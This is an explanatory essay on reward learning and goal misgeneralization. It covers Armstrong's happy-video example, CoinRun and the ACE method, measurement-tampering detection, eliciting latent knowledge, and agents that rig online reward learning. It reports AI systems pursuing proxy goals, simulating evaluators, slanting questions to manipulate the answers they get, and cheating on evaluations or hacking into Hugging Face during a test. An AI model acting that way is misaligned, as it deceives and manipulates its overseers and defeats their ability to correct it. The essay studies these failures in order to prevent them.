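The example has three states. The agent starts in a common state with a reward of 0, where each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability ε. Leaving takes it to the means state, which has a reward of −1, where it can stay or move on to the end state. The end state gives a large reward M, and the agent then returns to the common state.

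With ε = 0.01 and M = 20, a full cycle takes 102 steps on average and earns 19, or about 0.19 per step. If the learned reward gives the means 1 instead of −1, then under that reward staying there forever earns 1 per step and the full cycle earns about 0.21. The agent therefore stays, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible average. A β of about 6% would be enough to cause this failure here. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed β above zero causes it if M is large enough and ε small enough.

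The usual method of learning from human comparisons can produce this error by itself. It assumes that people judge a clip of behaviour by the rewards within the clip, but people also consider where the behaviour is leading. If each comparison is between two single steps from the same starting point, the learned reward equals V\* plus a constant, even with unlimited data. Longer clips produce some mixture of r and V\*. Here too, one set of choices fits two planner-reward pairs, because a far-sighted person with the reward r would make the same choices as a short-sighted person with the reward V\*.

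Something similar happened in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where an agent trained on a learned reward had to climb a ladder on its way to a key but stayed on the top rung. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder that is rewarded for a patient's brief abstentions from a compulsion. Because a cured patient provides no further reward, the system might keep producing them and never complete the treatment.

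Their proof that a slight confusion is enough covers only the three-state example, and they doubt that the exact formula for r̂ would hold in practice. They expect similar failures where highly rewarding states are hard to revisit but valuable steps towards them are easy to repeat. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) describes a possible remedy, which is to replace the poor assumption about the planner with a better model of human choice that includes both r and V\* and estimates both from the data.

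### How much weight is left for R1?

Commenters under Armstrong's original post disagreed about how many rival hypotheses R1 would have. One thought the proposal might work in a tiny world model with only two hypotheses, but that a model with many dimensions would have exponentially many, leaving an exponentially small weight on happy humans. That would also undermine the conservative mixture, because each candidate's share of the budget equals its weight.

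Another commenter replied that R1 would have many variants too. The important quantity is the total weight on all the rewards whose pursuit would make people happy, and training on videos of happy people might plausibly make that total large enough.

The first commenter agreed, provided that the extra dimensions were irrelevant to happiness. Suppose each new dimension gives the agent two ways to extend every reward. If the dimension is irrelevant, both ways are equally good for people, so the share of rewards that make people happy stays the same. If it is relevant and only one way makes people happy, the share halves. Ten such dimensions reduce the share to 1/1,024 of its original size.

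The commenter added that even irrelevant dimensions can do harm, because the same data then cover a smaller share of the possible situations. Ten yes-or-no features give 1,024 possible situations, and if 1,000 of them are labelled, 2²⁴ rules (about 17 million) still fit the labels. With twenty features there are about a million situations, and the number of rules that fit the same 1,000 labels has more than 300,000 digits.

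Counting rules in this way matters only if the agent gives them similar weights. But an agent that gave every rule the same weight could learn nothing about unlabelled situations, since for each one the answer would be "yes" under half of the remaining rules and "no" under the other half. It could not recognise a happy face in a new video, so it could not set out to fill the universe with such videos. Any agent capable enough to worry about must favour some rules over others. If it favours short ones, for example by halving the starting weight for each extra bit of length, adding more long rules does not drive R1's weight towards zero.

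A weaker form of the point about relevant dimensions still holds. If "happy" leaves ten important yes-or-no choices open and nothing favours the right answers, R1 becomes about a thousand times less likely. The reply about variants works only if either most choices don't matter to people or the agent already favours the right answers, and neither commenter offered evidence on either condition.

Armstrong told AXRP that he did not see the growing number of possible extensions of human values as much of a problem. Physicists use statistics to handle huge numbers of atoms, and he expected strange extensions to cancel out in a similar way. For every rule under which human life stops mattering, there is another under which it matters twice as much, and their average is the old value.

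Daniel Filan objected that someone could just as well pair "the same as yesterday" with "the opposite of yesterday". The average would then be zero, and the agent would stop valuing anything. Armstrong appealed to ordinary induction, as he had with the bank balance, but Filan pointed out that induction requires starting probabilities. Armstrong suggested basing them partly on simplicity and partly on how steady human values are in general. So the cancelling works only if the agent already assumes something about which changes are normal.

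### Which assumptions could an AI use?

These theorems apply to people too, yet people judge what others want and when others act irrationally, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they have not learned from observation. They call these normative assumptions and would like to find the smallest set an AI would need.

Some assumptions concern the planner. A learner could start by assuming people are rational apart from random errors, then adjust to the systematic mistakes it sees. Armstrong and Mindermann consider an early attempt at this promising. Other assumptions concern the reward. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents methods that assume a person's reward changes rarely or depends on a few shared features. These assumptions narrow the possibilities, but they would not separate R1 from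 R2, since both can stay constant and are easy to describe.

Another commenter on Armstrong's post suggested an assumption that favours R1 directly. The agent would treat a smile as evidence of a valuable mental state instead of valuing the smile itself, and would prioritise rewards that depend on others' minds. It would need to model the hidden causes behind its images and assign values to those causes.

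This could be combined with an assumption about the labeller. In the earlier calculation, R1 fell further behind R2 with every faked mood, because each one counted as an unexplained error. But if the agent assumes that labellers want happy people and can see only the screen, it would expect them to label a convincing fake smile as happy. R1 then predicts every label in D0 as well as R2 does. Describing the labeller takes some extra bits, but their number does not grow with the number of videos. The data no longer count against R1, so the agent can choose it on the basis of the assumption about minds.

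Designers may also add assumptions without noticing. Armstrong gives the example of a programmer who filters out clickbait by penalising articles written as lists. Because clickbait is content that attracts people's attention without being good for them, the filter contains a judgement about what is good for people. The filter tends to work because programmers' values resemble those of their users. A wrong assumption can do more damage than open uncertainty. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a mistaken model of human rewards can lead to disastrous decisions made with high confidence.

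Armstrong hopes that a small set of assumptions would let an AI use the large psychology literature on which human behaviours are biases. Without those assumptions, a study that calls some behaviour a bias is only text to the agent. He guesses that the first 2% of the work might be the hardest and the remaining 98% easy.

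## Does the intended reward turn up among the candidates?

An agent can ask about R1 or give it a share of the budget only if R1 is on its list of candidates. Armstrong believes it usually will be, his critics doubt it, and neither side has a proof. Experiments can at least test this in small worlds where the experimenters know which reward they intended.

### What ordinary training finds in CoinRun

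The best-known of these worlds is CoinRun, in which an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else. The coin was always at the right end of the level during training. When the experimenters put it elsewhere, the agent usually ran past it.

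The agent had two trained parts, an actor that chose its actions and a critic that estimated how much reward each situation would lead to. In the same training run, they learned different proxies for the reward, and neither learned the intended goal of getting the coin. The critic gave high estimates near the end wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. When the experimenters let the agent pass through the wall, the actor kept going right in all 114 cases. It would have stayed near the wall if it had shared the critic's proxy.

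A proxy can be easier to learn than the intended goal because it depends on simpler features or the agent achieves it more often. In another of the games, the agent earned a reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When the mazes instead had twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect keys it could not use.

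Researchers call the tendency to favour simple features "simplicity bias". *Agree to Disagree* (2022), which introduced the D-BAT method, reports the same pattern in image classifiers. The models use only the simplest feature that predicts the labels unless training forces them to disagree with one another.

A few informative examples can be enough to overcome the bias. The CoinRun agent did much better when just 2% of its training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization*, which replicated the failure, found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of the level taught an agent to find them anywhere. But a maze agent trained with cheese in the top right corner kept using that location as a guide until the experimenters had spread the cheese over quite a large area.

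This remedy does not work for the happy videos. CoinRun gives reward only for the coin, so every level where the coin is not at the end is evidence that the coin is the intended reward. But the labels in D0 come from people looking at a screen. In the earlier example, looking happy and being happy differed in two of the 100 videos, and both labels matched how the person looked.

### Two rewards from fifty levels

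The company Aligned AI tried to recover the intended reward without new reward information, using its Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE). *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) describes the test. ACE learned from ordinary levels which situations earned a reward. It then explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, moving mostly to the right, and saved images from the first 50 time steps of each. From these images and the old rewards, it produced two candidates, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin.

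The researchers built two agents from the candidates. The first, a "prudent" agent, maximised the average of the two rewards. For the second, a person could compare two images, one scoring highly under each candidate, and pick the one that deserved the reward. With the coin reward selected, this agent trained for 100,000 steps on the new kind of level, using only ACE's estimate of that reward. The table shows how often each agent got a randomly placed coin.

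| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin | Margin over the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: random moves and jumps to the right | 55.50% | – |
| Standard agent | 59.13% | 3.63 points |
| Prudent ACE agent | 65.42% | 9.92 points |
| ACE agent after one human choice | 71.70% | 16.20 points |

The prudent agent's margin was about 2.7 times the standard agent's, and the human choice raised this to about 4.5 times. These ratios make the effect look larger than it was, because an agent that just keeps going right picks up the coin in more than half of the levels. The agents' behaviour is better evidence. In one level, the standard agent left the coin behind and jumped up and down against the end wall, while the ACE agent turned back to get the coin.

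Even with the right reward selected, the agent missed the coin in 28% of levels. Armstrong and colleagues do not say how well an agent trained on the game's real reward would have done in those levels, so the misses could come from errors in the learned reward or from collisions with monsters and lava.

These are the company's own figures. The paper describes ACE as proprietary, does not explain how it works and does not link to any code, so outsiders could not have repeated the test from the paper alone. The replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* covered the original failure, not ACE's solution to it.

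According to Fortune (2023), Armstrong saw good progress with half as many levels, and the company wanted a version that would find the right objective the first time it encountered unfamiliar data, which would be a much harder test. Exploring 50 levels of a video game does no harm, but an agent that acts in the world may do harm while collecting the examples it needs to distinguish its candidate rewards.

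### Happy faces and coloured bars

Aligned AI had already set a similar problem for image classifiers in 2022. *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* introduces HappyFaces, a set of pictures of faces with "HAPPY" or "SAD" written across them. In the labelled pictures, the word is always "HAPPY" on smiling faces and "SAD" on the others. The unlabelled pictures include all four combinations, and the task is to produce one classifier for the expression and another for the word.

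In his AXRP interview, Armstrong described the example as a toy model of wireheading. An AI rewarded for "happy" pictures might gain the ability to change the text, and could then produce unsmiling faces marked "HAPPY".

The benchmark measures how few mismatched pictures a method needs. The mix rate is the share of unlabelled pictures in which face and word conflict. Two classifiers that both read the word would be right about every word and about half of the expressions, an average of 0.75, so only scores above 0.75 mean much. Aligned AI's method, then unpublished, scored 0.925 at a mix rate of 10% and averaged 0.903 over rates from 0 to 30%.

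A commenter thought the test looked like an ordinary sorting problem. A program could sort the unlabelled pictures into four groups by appearance. Two of the groups also occur in the labelled data, one as happy and the other as sad. The other two can be assigned in two ways, which give the two classifiers. The commenter did not expect this method to win, since the initial sorting ignores useful information in the labels.

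It would fail completely on R1 and R2 if the agent observed only pixels, because a perfect fabricated video would be grouped with a real one.

The commenters also discussed cropping each picture and training one classifier on the face and another on the text. That would be cheating, because it relies on a person already knowing which two features matter. One commenter added that he would welcome such knowledge in a safety product he was paying for. Designers who suspect a particular confusion, such as the one between people and videos, can account for it in the design, while ACE is meant for confusions they have not thought of.

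Aligned AI also tried a case with a stronger simplicity bias, in which smiling faces had a red bar underneath and frowning faces had a blue one. The colour of a bar is a far simpler feature than a facial expression. The company said that ACE still separated colour from expression, but gave no score in its announcement.

### ACE in the open

In 2025 the method itself finally appeared. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, describe a version for classifying images and text. As in DivDis, several heads all have to fit the labelled data. ACE then looks for the unlabelled examples on which the heads already disagree the most, and trains them to disagree about those examples with more confidence. With two heads, the penalty on the unlabelled data is

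(1/k₀₁) Σ over T₀₁ of [ℓ(0 | x, θ₁) + ℓ(1 | x, θ₂)] + (1/k₁₀) Σ over T₁₀ of [ℓ(1 | x, θ₁) + ℓ(0 | x, θ₂)]

T₀₁ is the set of k₀₁ examples for which head 1 is most likely to output 0 and head 2 to output 1, and T₁₀ is the same with the outputs swapped. ℓ is the usual penalty for not giving the stated output, and θ₁ and θ₂ are the parameters of the two heads.

Suppose there are 1,000 unlabelled pictures and the designers assume that the two concepts conflict in at least 10% of them. ACE picks 50 pictures for each of the two kinds of disagreement and lets the heads agree on the other 900. Two heads with different random starting points always differ a little, and training turns that difference into two distinct rules.

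Benoit and colleagues found that DivDis and D-BAT each work best at one particular mix rate. ACE needs only a lower limit on that rate. Daniels and colleagues prove that the correct set of rules has the lowest possible loss if the concepts match perfectly in the labelled data and the limit is no higher than the true rate.

Daniels and colleagues compared the methods on six datasets at mix rates from 10% to 100%. With its limit set at 10%, ACE did best when the true rate was also 10%. With a limit of 50%, it did best at every rate from 50% up but poorly below that. Choosing the limit therefore still requires knowing roughly how often the two readings differ. Daniels and colleagues suggest trying a range of limits and keeping the highest one that does not noticeably worsen the loss on held-out data, but they admit that their cut-off is somewhat ad hoc. If only one scene in a thousand in the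 agent's experience involved a fabricated video or an unfilmed happy person, a limit of 10% would force ACE's heads to disagree about ordinary scenes as well.

On the original version of Waterbirds, in which a few labelled birds appear on the "wrong" background, ACE with a 50% limit identified the bird correctly in 92.8% of cases, and DivDis in 91.0%. The difference was larger for the head that learned the background, which was correct in 90.7% of cases with ACE and 72.9% with DivDis. ACE's advantage was therefore mostly in learning the unwanted candidate more accurately. This still helps because an agent needs a clear idea of R2 to find situations where it differs from R1.

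Another of their tests, measurement tampering detection, is closer to the happy videos. A model learns from cases where the measurements of an outcome are always accurate, so "the outcome is good" and "the measurements look good" fit the same labels. It then has to tell real successes from fake ones in cases where an agent may have tampered with the measurements. About 10% of these cases were fakes.

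The best method in the comparison checks the separate measurements for evidence of tampering. It scored an AUC of 0.985 on a dataset about a diamond in a vault and 0.961 on a dataset of generated stories. ACE, which did not use the measurements in the untrusted cases, came within 0.01 of the best method on the vault data and clearly beat all the other methods on the stories. This is the most encouraging result for Armstrong's conjecture, because the unwanted candidate here is a measurement and the wanted one is what the measurement was supposed to track.

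ACE had some help, though, because the designers knew that the agent never tampered when the outcome was good. They could therefore train the heads on only one kind of disagreement, in which the measurements look good but the outcome is bad. They also used this knowledge to choose which head to keep. The matching assumption for D0 would be that R1 is lower than R2 whenever the two disagree. That holds for fabricated videos, but not for happy people off camera, where R1 is higher.

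Daniels and colleagues name a more basic limitation. Heads can disagree because of a feature that has nothing to do with either concept, as long as they all fit the labels. An agent's list might then contain R2 and something irrelevant. (Aligned AI paid for part of the work, two of the six authors work there, and the paper describes ACE as "patent pending".)

### Which goals win, and why

Methods like ACE aim to produce several candidate rewards, but an agent trained in the ordinary way pursues whichever one it happens to learn. Brown and Young (2026) looked for patterns in which reward agents learn in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. Their agents moved through small mazes towards an object with a certain colour and shape, such as a red cross. Reaching it earned 1 point, and every other move lost 0.1. "Go to crosses", "go to red things" and "go to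 red crosses" all fit this training equally well.

In the experiment, 12 agents each trained on one object, and copies of them then trained on a second object, giving 108 agents in all. Every agent then ran mazes with two objects to choose between, covering 276 different pairs with 100 attempts per pair. The agents mostly behaved consistently in these mazes, though nothing in training had required it. In about 90% of the clear-cut pairs held back for testing, a single score for each object, like a chess rating, correctly predicted which one an agent would reach more often.

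Shape usually mattered more than colour. Crosses had the strongest influence and black the weakest, perhaps because the maze walls were black too. There were exceptions. An agent trained on a red diamond, for example, went mainly for red things. In the earlier maze experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, colour mattered more. An agent trained to find a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time.

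Brown and Young attribute the preference for shape to the type of network they used. Which reading is simpler therefore depends on the learner and the particular features, not just on the reward. This makes it harder to predict whether an agent would find people or pixels the simpler explanation of D0.

An agent's training history also mattered. Agents that had learned to pursue a blue diamond still favoured blue things and diamonds after further training on a cross. If the two objects shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and valued the new feature much less than it would have without the earlier training.

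Brown and Young explain this with a simple model. An object's value to the agent is the sum of the values of its features, and training on an object raises those values until the total reaches a fixed level. Suppose that level is 1, every feature starts at 0, and all features are equally easy to learn. Training on a red cross then gives "red" and "cross" a value of ½ each. But if the agent has already trained on a red diamond, "red" starts at ½, and training on the red cross splits the remaining ½ evenly between "red" and "cross".

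| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | ½ | 0 | ½ |
| Red diamond, then red cross | ¾ | ½ | ¼ |
| Red cross, then red diamond | ¾ | ¼ | ½ |

The full model also allows some features to be easier to learn than others, and training on one feature to affect the value of another. With 57 fitted parameters for 298 agents, including some trained with a distracting second object in the maze, it correctly predicted the preferred object in about 88% of clear-cut cases. A version that used only the last stage of training was right in 77%. A version that included both stages but not their order did almost as well as the full model, so order has a small effect.

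If the same thing happened with D0, an agent that had first come to value happy faces on a screen would already be close to its target, and further training on the videos would do little to make it value people. An agent that already valued people would have the opposite bias. Designers therefore have a reason to care about what an agent learns before it sees the videos, though a result from coloured shapes may not carry over to human happiness. Brown and Young used one type of network and one kind of maze, and trained each agent only once. They also measured which goals the agents pursued, and an agent that runs towards red things might still have been able to produce "go to crosses" as a candidate if its training had required one.

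### Would a capable agent work it out?

Small agents that chase shapes may be a poor guide to powerful ones. A commenter on Aligned AI's CoinRun announcement argued that the problem largely disappears as AIs become more capable, because any AI able to do science has to notice when its evidence fits two hypotheses and find an experiment that distinguishes them. If such an AI met a level with the coin in the middle, it would see that "get the coin" and "go right" both fit its past rewards, give them roughly equal probability, and then try each or ask a human. The commenter added that an AI unable to do this could not do science and so could not improve itself, which would make it much less dangerous unless somebody put it in charge of weapons or it was extremely persuasive.

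The argument is persuasive that the intended reward would be among the candidates. A system that understands cameras, actors and computer animation could probably formulate the difference between a happy person and a video of one. The argument is less persuasive about how the system would choose between the candidates. It assumes equal starting probabilities, but in the earlier calculation the labels already favoured R2 by 14 bits. Trying each option also helps only if the reward the agent receives depends on the intended goal. In CoinRun, touching the coin would show which reward was correct, as long as the game was still giving rewards. But if an agent showed a fabricated video to people who could see only the screen, they would label it "happy", and the experiment would count in favour of R2.

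Armstrong set out a different objection in 2026. An AI can test its beliefs about the world against the world and drop concepts it doesn't need, but it can't test values this way. It might predict events perfectly well by modelling atoms, with no concept of "human", yet people would not want it to drop humans from its goals as a result. An AI might also work out exactly which values its designers had in mind and still pursue others. He therefore wants to build a mechanism for extending values into an AI's goals from the start, while the AI is still weak. He concedes that this would probably also make AIs more capable, which is itself a risk.

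Armstrong also doubts that today's language models reliably detect when a description has left out the important concept. Plato is said to have defined man as a featherless biped, and Diogenes to have answered by holding up a plucked chicken. Armstrong described the scene to Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 without mentioning a chicken. He wrote that Diogenes held a small pale fellow by the neck and argued that the fellow was too stupid to be human. The model classified the fellow as clearly human. Its output mentioned the resemblance to the old story and recommended using a chicken instead, but did not raise the possibility that the fellow might be a chicken.

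A reader objected that Plato's audience could see the bird, while the model was given only a few misleading words. The objection is fair, and one prompt to one model is weak evidence. Still, the model plainly had all the knowledge needed to produce the right hypothesis and did not produce it.

The same reader pointed to recent cases in which capable models seemed to pursue success in the narrowest plausible sense. According to the reader, METR, which evaluates AI systems, had failed to evaluate OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated so much. The reader also said that a more capable model had hacked into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, while working on a test task. The reader thought it was looking for the answers.

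If the reader is right, these cases fit Armstrong's distinction between knowing the intended goal and pursuing it. A model that searches for the answers to a test can presumably distinguish a high score from a job done well. It would then have had both readings available and still acted on the wrong one. But a model could also cheat out of habit, because training rewarded shortcuts, without ever comparing the two readings.

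## Can human feedback tell the candidates apart?

Once R1 and R2 are both on the agent's list of candidate rewards, a single correct answer can show which one the designers meant. In the CoinRun test, a person could give that answer because the coin was visible in the images. The happy videos are harder to judge because a screen doesn't show whether a real person is behind the picture.

### What the screen hides

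Suppose the agent shows someone a recording of a happy human and a perfect fabrication, and asks whether each deserves a reward. The person will approve both clips whether they want happy humans or videos of happy humans, so their answers do not help the agent choose between R1 and R2. Asking more people would not help, because none of them could tell the clips apart by watching them.

Instead of showing a situation on a screen, the agent can describe it in words, for example a happy human whom nobody is filming. A fabricated clip also becomes a useful example if the agent says that it is fabricated. But in both cases the agent supplies a fact that the person cannot see for themselves, so the designers depend on the agent to describe situations accurately, including when it later reports how many people it has made happy.

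### Agents that learn to predict the evaluator

Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of training an AI to report honestly on facts the questioner cannot observe. Korbinian Friedl, Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues formalize it in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. In their first example, an AI answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Its developers read the same reports, so they can check an answer about the temperature but not one about sunshine, and they cannot make the reward depend directly on whether the sun was shining.

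An answer is truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the one the agent considers most probable. A football referee who believes a linesman's mistaken call and repeats it is honest but not truthful. Friedl and colleagues prove that truthfulness and honesty coincide for a sufficiently capable agent whose observations determine the right answer. It therefore seems sensible to reward true answers in training and expect honesty to follow.

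However, the evaluator who gives the reward can be wrong. Let Y be the truth, E the evaluator's best guess and D the agent's answer. The designers want D = Y, but training rewards D = E. An agent that always aims for D = E is an "evaluation simulator". In the happy-video example, Y is whether there is a happy human and E is what the evaluator concludes from the screen, so the simulator corresponds closely to R2.

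The main lemma covers goal-environment ambiguity, where two goals produce the same behaviour in training. It assumes that in some new situation every policy that is optimal for the second goal does very badly on the first, and that the training method might produce any agent that performs perfectly in training. The method might then produce an agent that pursues the second goal in the new situation. The proof uses an agent that pursues the second goal everywhere with complete competence. This agent performs perfectly in training, so it is one of the agents the method might produce.

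Two theorems apply this to evaluators. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, then every agent that performs perfectly is an evaluation simulator. For example, actors faked the mood in two of the 100 videos. If the agent can spot the fakes and the labeller can't, an honest agent contradicts two labels and scores 98, while a simulator scores 100. If the agent can't spot them either, an honest agent makes the same guesses as the labeller and also scores 100. So the better an agent is at detecting faked moods, the more training on these labels pushes it away from R1.

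The second theorem concerns an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. For instance, an engineer might label simple programs correctly but miss subtle bugs in code written to deceive. "Say what is true" and "say what the engineer would say" earn the same reward in training, so by the lemma, training may produce either agent. If the two faked moods were removed from D0, training could still fail but would no longer be certain to.

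The "impossibility" in the title means that training cannot be certain to produce an honest agent. The second theorem gives no probability of failure, and it assumes that the training method is equally likely to produce any agent that performs perfectly. Real training methods favour some rules over others, as the experiments with coloured shapes showed. If Armstrong is right that a good world model favours rules about people, honest agents might be common in practice. The first theorem gives less reason to hope for this, because the honest agent scores worse in its setting. But it covers only perfect performance, which real training usually doesn't reach.

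Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and its developers share one set of variables, so that "happy human" means the same thing to both. For their first theorem, they assume that the agent's answer affects only its reward. Neither assumption can be relied on in practice.

Friedl and colleagues offer no solution, but they mention two ways developers could do better. The first is to make a latent fact observable, as happened when Johann Galle saw Neptune through a telescope in 1846, after astronomers had inferred its existence from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. Visiting the people in the videos would do the same, though Friedl and colleagues doubt that developers could ever observe every fact of interest. The second is to use interpretability methods to base feedback on the agent's internal workings, since the impossibility result covers only feedback on behaviour.

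Economists know how to design rules that reward honesty, but their methods don't carry over easily to training. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, the best strategy is to bid what the object is worth to you. This works because bidders already know what they want and the auctioneer hands over the object to the winner. Training has to shape the agent's goals, and the agent has to stay honest when nobody is rewarding its answers.

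### Modelling what the evaluator believes

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, accept that evaluators make mistakes and try to interpret their feedback better. They give the example of an early experiment in which an AI was supposed to grasp a ball with a simulated robot hand. The evaluators watched a video and sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. An ordinary learner would assign reward to placing the hand there, but one that modeled the evaluators' belief that the hand was holding the ball could assign reward to grasping instead.

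In their model, λ_ω(ξ) is how strongly feature ω is present in a history ξ, and R(ω) is how much the person likes that feature. The history's true value is

G(ξ) = Σ_ω λ_ω(ξ) · R(ω)

The person sees only an observation o, and believes that each feature is present to the degree ε_ω(o). Their feedback is therefore

G_O(o) = Σ_ω ε_ω(o) · R(ω)

A learner that knows ε can work out R from the feedback, and then use λ to value what really happened.

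The happy videos need two features, a happy human and a video of one, which the person values at a and b. Both a real recording and a perfect fabrication make the person believe that both features are present, so the feedback is a + b each time. If it is always 1, then R1 (a = 1, b = 0), R2 (a = 0, b = 1) and everything in between fit. Lang and Forré prove that this ambiguity disappears if the evaluator's beliefs linearly cover all the combinations of features that can occur. One more kind of observation is enough here. Somebody who hears about an unfilmed happy human believes that only the first feature is present, so their feedback is a. If they answer 1, then a = 1 and b = 0. The learner can now give a known fabrication a score of 0, even though a person watching it would have given it 1.

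This is a precise version of the earlier suggestion that the agent should assume its labellers can see only the screen. The method requires the learner to know which clips are fabricated and the designers to know what the evaluator believed. If an evaluator had recognised a clip as an animation and liked it anyway, a learner that assumed they had been fooled would credit the wrong feature.

Lang and Forré don't expect anyone to specify a person's beliefs exactly. They prove that a less precise model can replace the true one if it can represent all the values and feedback that the true one allows and leaves no ambiguity. They suggest building such a model from a large pretrained network, whose internal features might translate into human concepts by a linear map. The proposal is preliminary and their work is theoretical, but the problem it addresses already occurs in practice. They cite research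 in which language models misled people who had little time or expertise into thinking that answers and programs were better than they were.

### Finding a question that a person can answer

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies brain-like AI, was cautiously optimistic that an agent could generate several hypotheses and detect when they conflict, but much less sure what should happen next. The designers of an image classifier can show a person some pictures. But an advanced agent's concepts may be abstract statistical patterns, built from layers of other patterns in what it senses and does. When two such concepts conflict, there may be nothing to show, and Byrnes did not know how anyone would write code to ask a person about them.

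He also saw no principled way to decide when the agent should ask. An agent that stops at every slight conflict would be far less useful than one that continues, a loss that AI safety researchers call an alignment tax. Its developers would be tempted to make it ask less often.

Byrnes considered letting the agent find the right question itself, since an agent that wanted to learn what people want could use its own intelligence to do so. But asking would then no longer be a safeguard against mistakes in that part of its motivation. If training had instead given it the goal "get people to approve my plans", it would still ask questions, and they might be very well phrased, but it would choose them to win approval. Nothing outside its motivation would make it check whether that motivation was right.

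This objection is weaker for language models, which can easily describe the difference between R1 and R2 in a sentence. But we cannot tell from this description whether the concept it describes is the one that guides the model's actions, so the problem of latent knowledge returns.

Armstrong comes closest to answering this question in *The blue minimising robot and model splintering*, which tells the story of a robot that learns to fire a laser at blue objects, then notices that most of them are dyed cancer cells. It acts cautiously with both possible goals in mind and asks its programmers which they meant. Later it finds systematic biases in their answers and begins to check its goal against idealised versions of the programmers. Eventually it can predict and manipulate them so well that it learns nothing new from their feedback, and from then on it stays somewhat conservative.

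A reader asked why the robot would care about the idealised goal and not just its reward signal. The reply was that getting it to do so is the aim. It is easy to program an AI that doesn't care much about its reward signal, but hard to make it not care in the specific way that matches people's preferences. A person who had to pursue some goal and knew their reward signal would be corrupted and oversimplified could take precautions, and the AI should do something similar. The reply describes how an AI would behave if the problem were solved, but gives no method for producing that behaviour.

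As a more specific precaution, the robot in the story lowers the probability of any proxy that fits its rewards too well, because a perfect fit suggests wireheading. With D0 this would count against R2, which fits all 100 labels, and in favour of R1, which fits 98. But a commenter asked what happens if the robot has found the one feature that actually determines success. In CoinRun, for example, the coin predicts the reward perfectly and is also the right goal.

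In *Value generalisation 2*, a 2026 post, Armstrong argues that an AI with a limited ability to extend values would have a reason to involve people, because their judgement would still be better than its own. It would consult them when their answers were most useful and keep them informed enough to answer well. He also proposes including human control among the AI's starting values, so that this control would last after the AI stopped needing help.

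If this works, it answers Byrnes's worry about unanswerable questions, because an AI that can pick out the important features of a situation can also explain them. His worry about motivation remains, because an AI that extended its values badly might also extend "keep people in control" badly, and its questions would then fail too. Armstrong adds that an AI would be more useful even if it could only recognise an unfamiliar situation and then stop or call a human. Byrnes thought a simple monitor could probably recognise such situations, and it would not depend on the agent's good intentions.

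### When the agent can influence the answer

An agent that learns its reward while acting may be able to choose what it learns. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) analyse this danger in *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online*.

Suppose the agent takes its reward to be whichever one the person names. Pursuing R1 is worth 5 if R1 is the reward, pursuing R2 is worth 10 if R2 is the reward, and pursuing the wrong one is worth nothing. A neutral question has a 90% chance of getting the answer R1 and a 10% chance of getting R2. The agent can also ask a slanted question that always gets the answer R2. The neutral question is worth 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 10 = 5.5 on average and the slanted one is worth 10, so the agent asks the slanted one.

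The agent would slant the question even if doing so reduced both rewards by 1, since 9 is still more than 5.5. Yet pursuing R2 without asking anything would have been better by 1 under both rewards, so the agent gives up reward just to get the answer it wants. Armstrong and his co-authors show that such agents can also refuse to learn, or appear to "learn" what they already know.

They define two properties that a learning rule should have. A rule is unriggable if the agent's actions cannot change the average probability that each reward will have once learning is over. The rule in the example fails this test, because R1's average probability is 90% after the neutral question and zero after the slanted one. A rule is uninfluenceable if the agent learns about its reward only by learning facts about its environment:

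P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h)

Here h is what the agent has seen, and μ is a possible environment, including what the designers in it want. The agent can learn from its actions which environment it is in, but its actions cannot change which reward is right in that environment.

Under such a rule, the agent in the example would treat the answer as evidence about what the designers already want. It would learn nothing from the slanted question, so if it starts out 90% confident in R1, it would pursue R1 for an average of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. The neutral question is still worth 5.5, so the agent now prefers to ask that one.

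Every uninfluenceable rule is unriggable, but an agent can still influence some unriggable rules. Suppose a fair coin, which nobody has seen yet, will determine the reward, and the agent can choose whether heads stands for R1 or R2. R1's average probability is one half either way, so the rule is unriggable. But if heads also makes R2 easy to earn and tails makes R1 easy to earn, the agent can choose heads to stand for R2, so that the correct reward is always the easier one.

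If the agent could rig the rule for learning its reward, designers can repair the rule by choosing a harmless policy in advance. The agent's reward is then whatever it would have learned by following that policy, for example by asking the neutral question. Slanting the question it actually asks no longer changes the reward, but the agent has to work out how the person would have answered the neutral one.

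None of this makes the learned reward correct. The agent cannot influence what a person would have concluded from the screen, but a rule based on that fact leads directly to R2.

### Training where the goals come apart

Feedback works much better when the designers can get the right reward in situations where the candidate rewards differ, even if they don't know beforehand which situations those are. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies a mouse that looks for cheese in a maze. The cheese is usually in the top-left corner, so "go to the corner" is a proxy for "go to the cheese".

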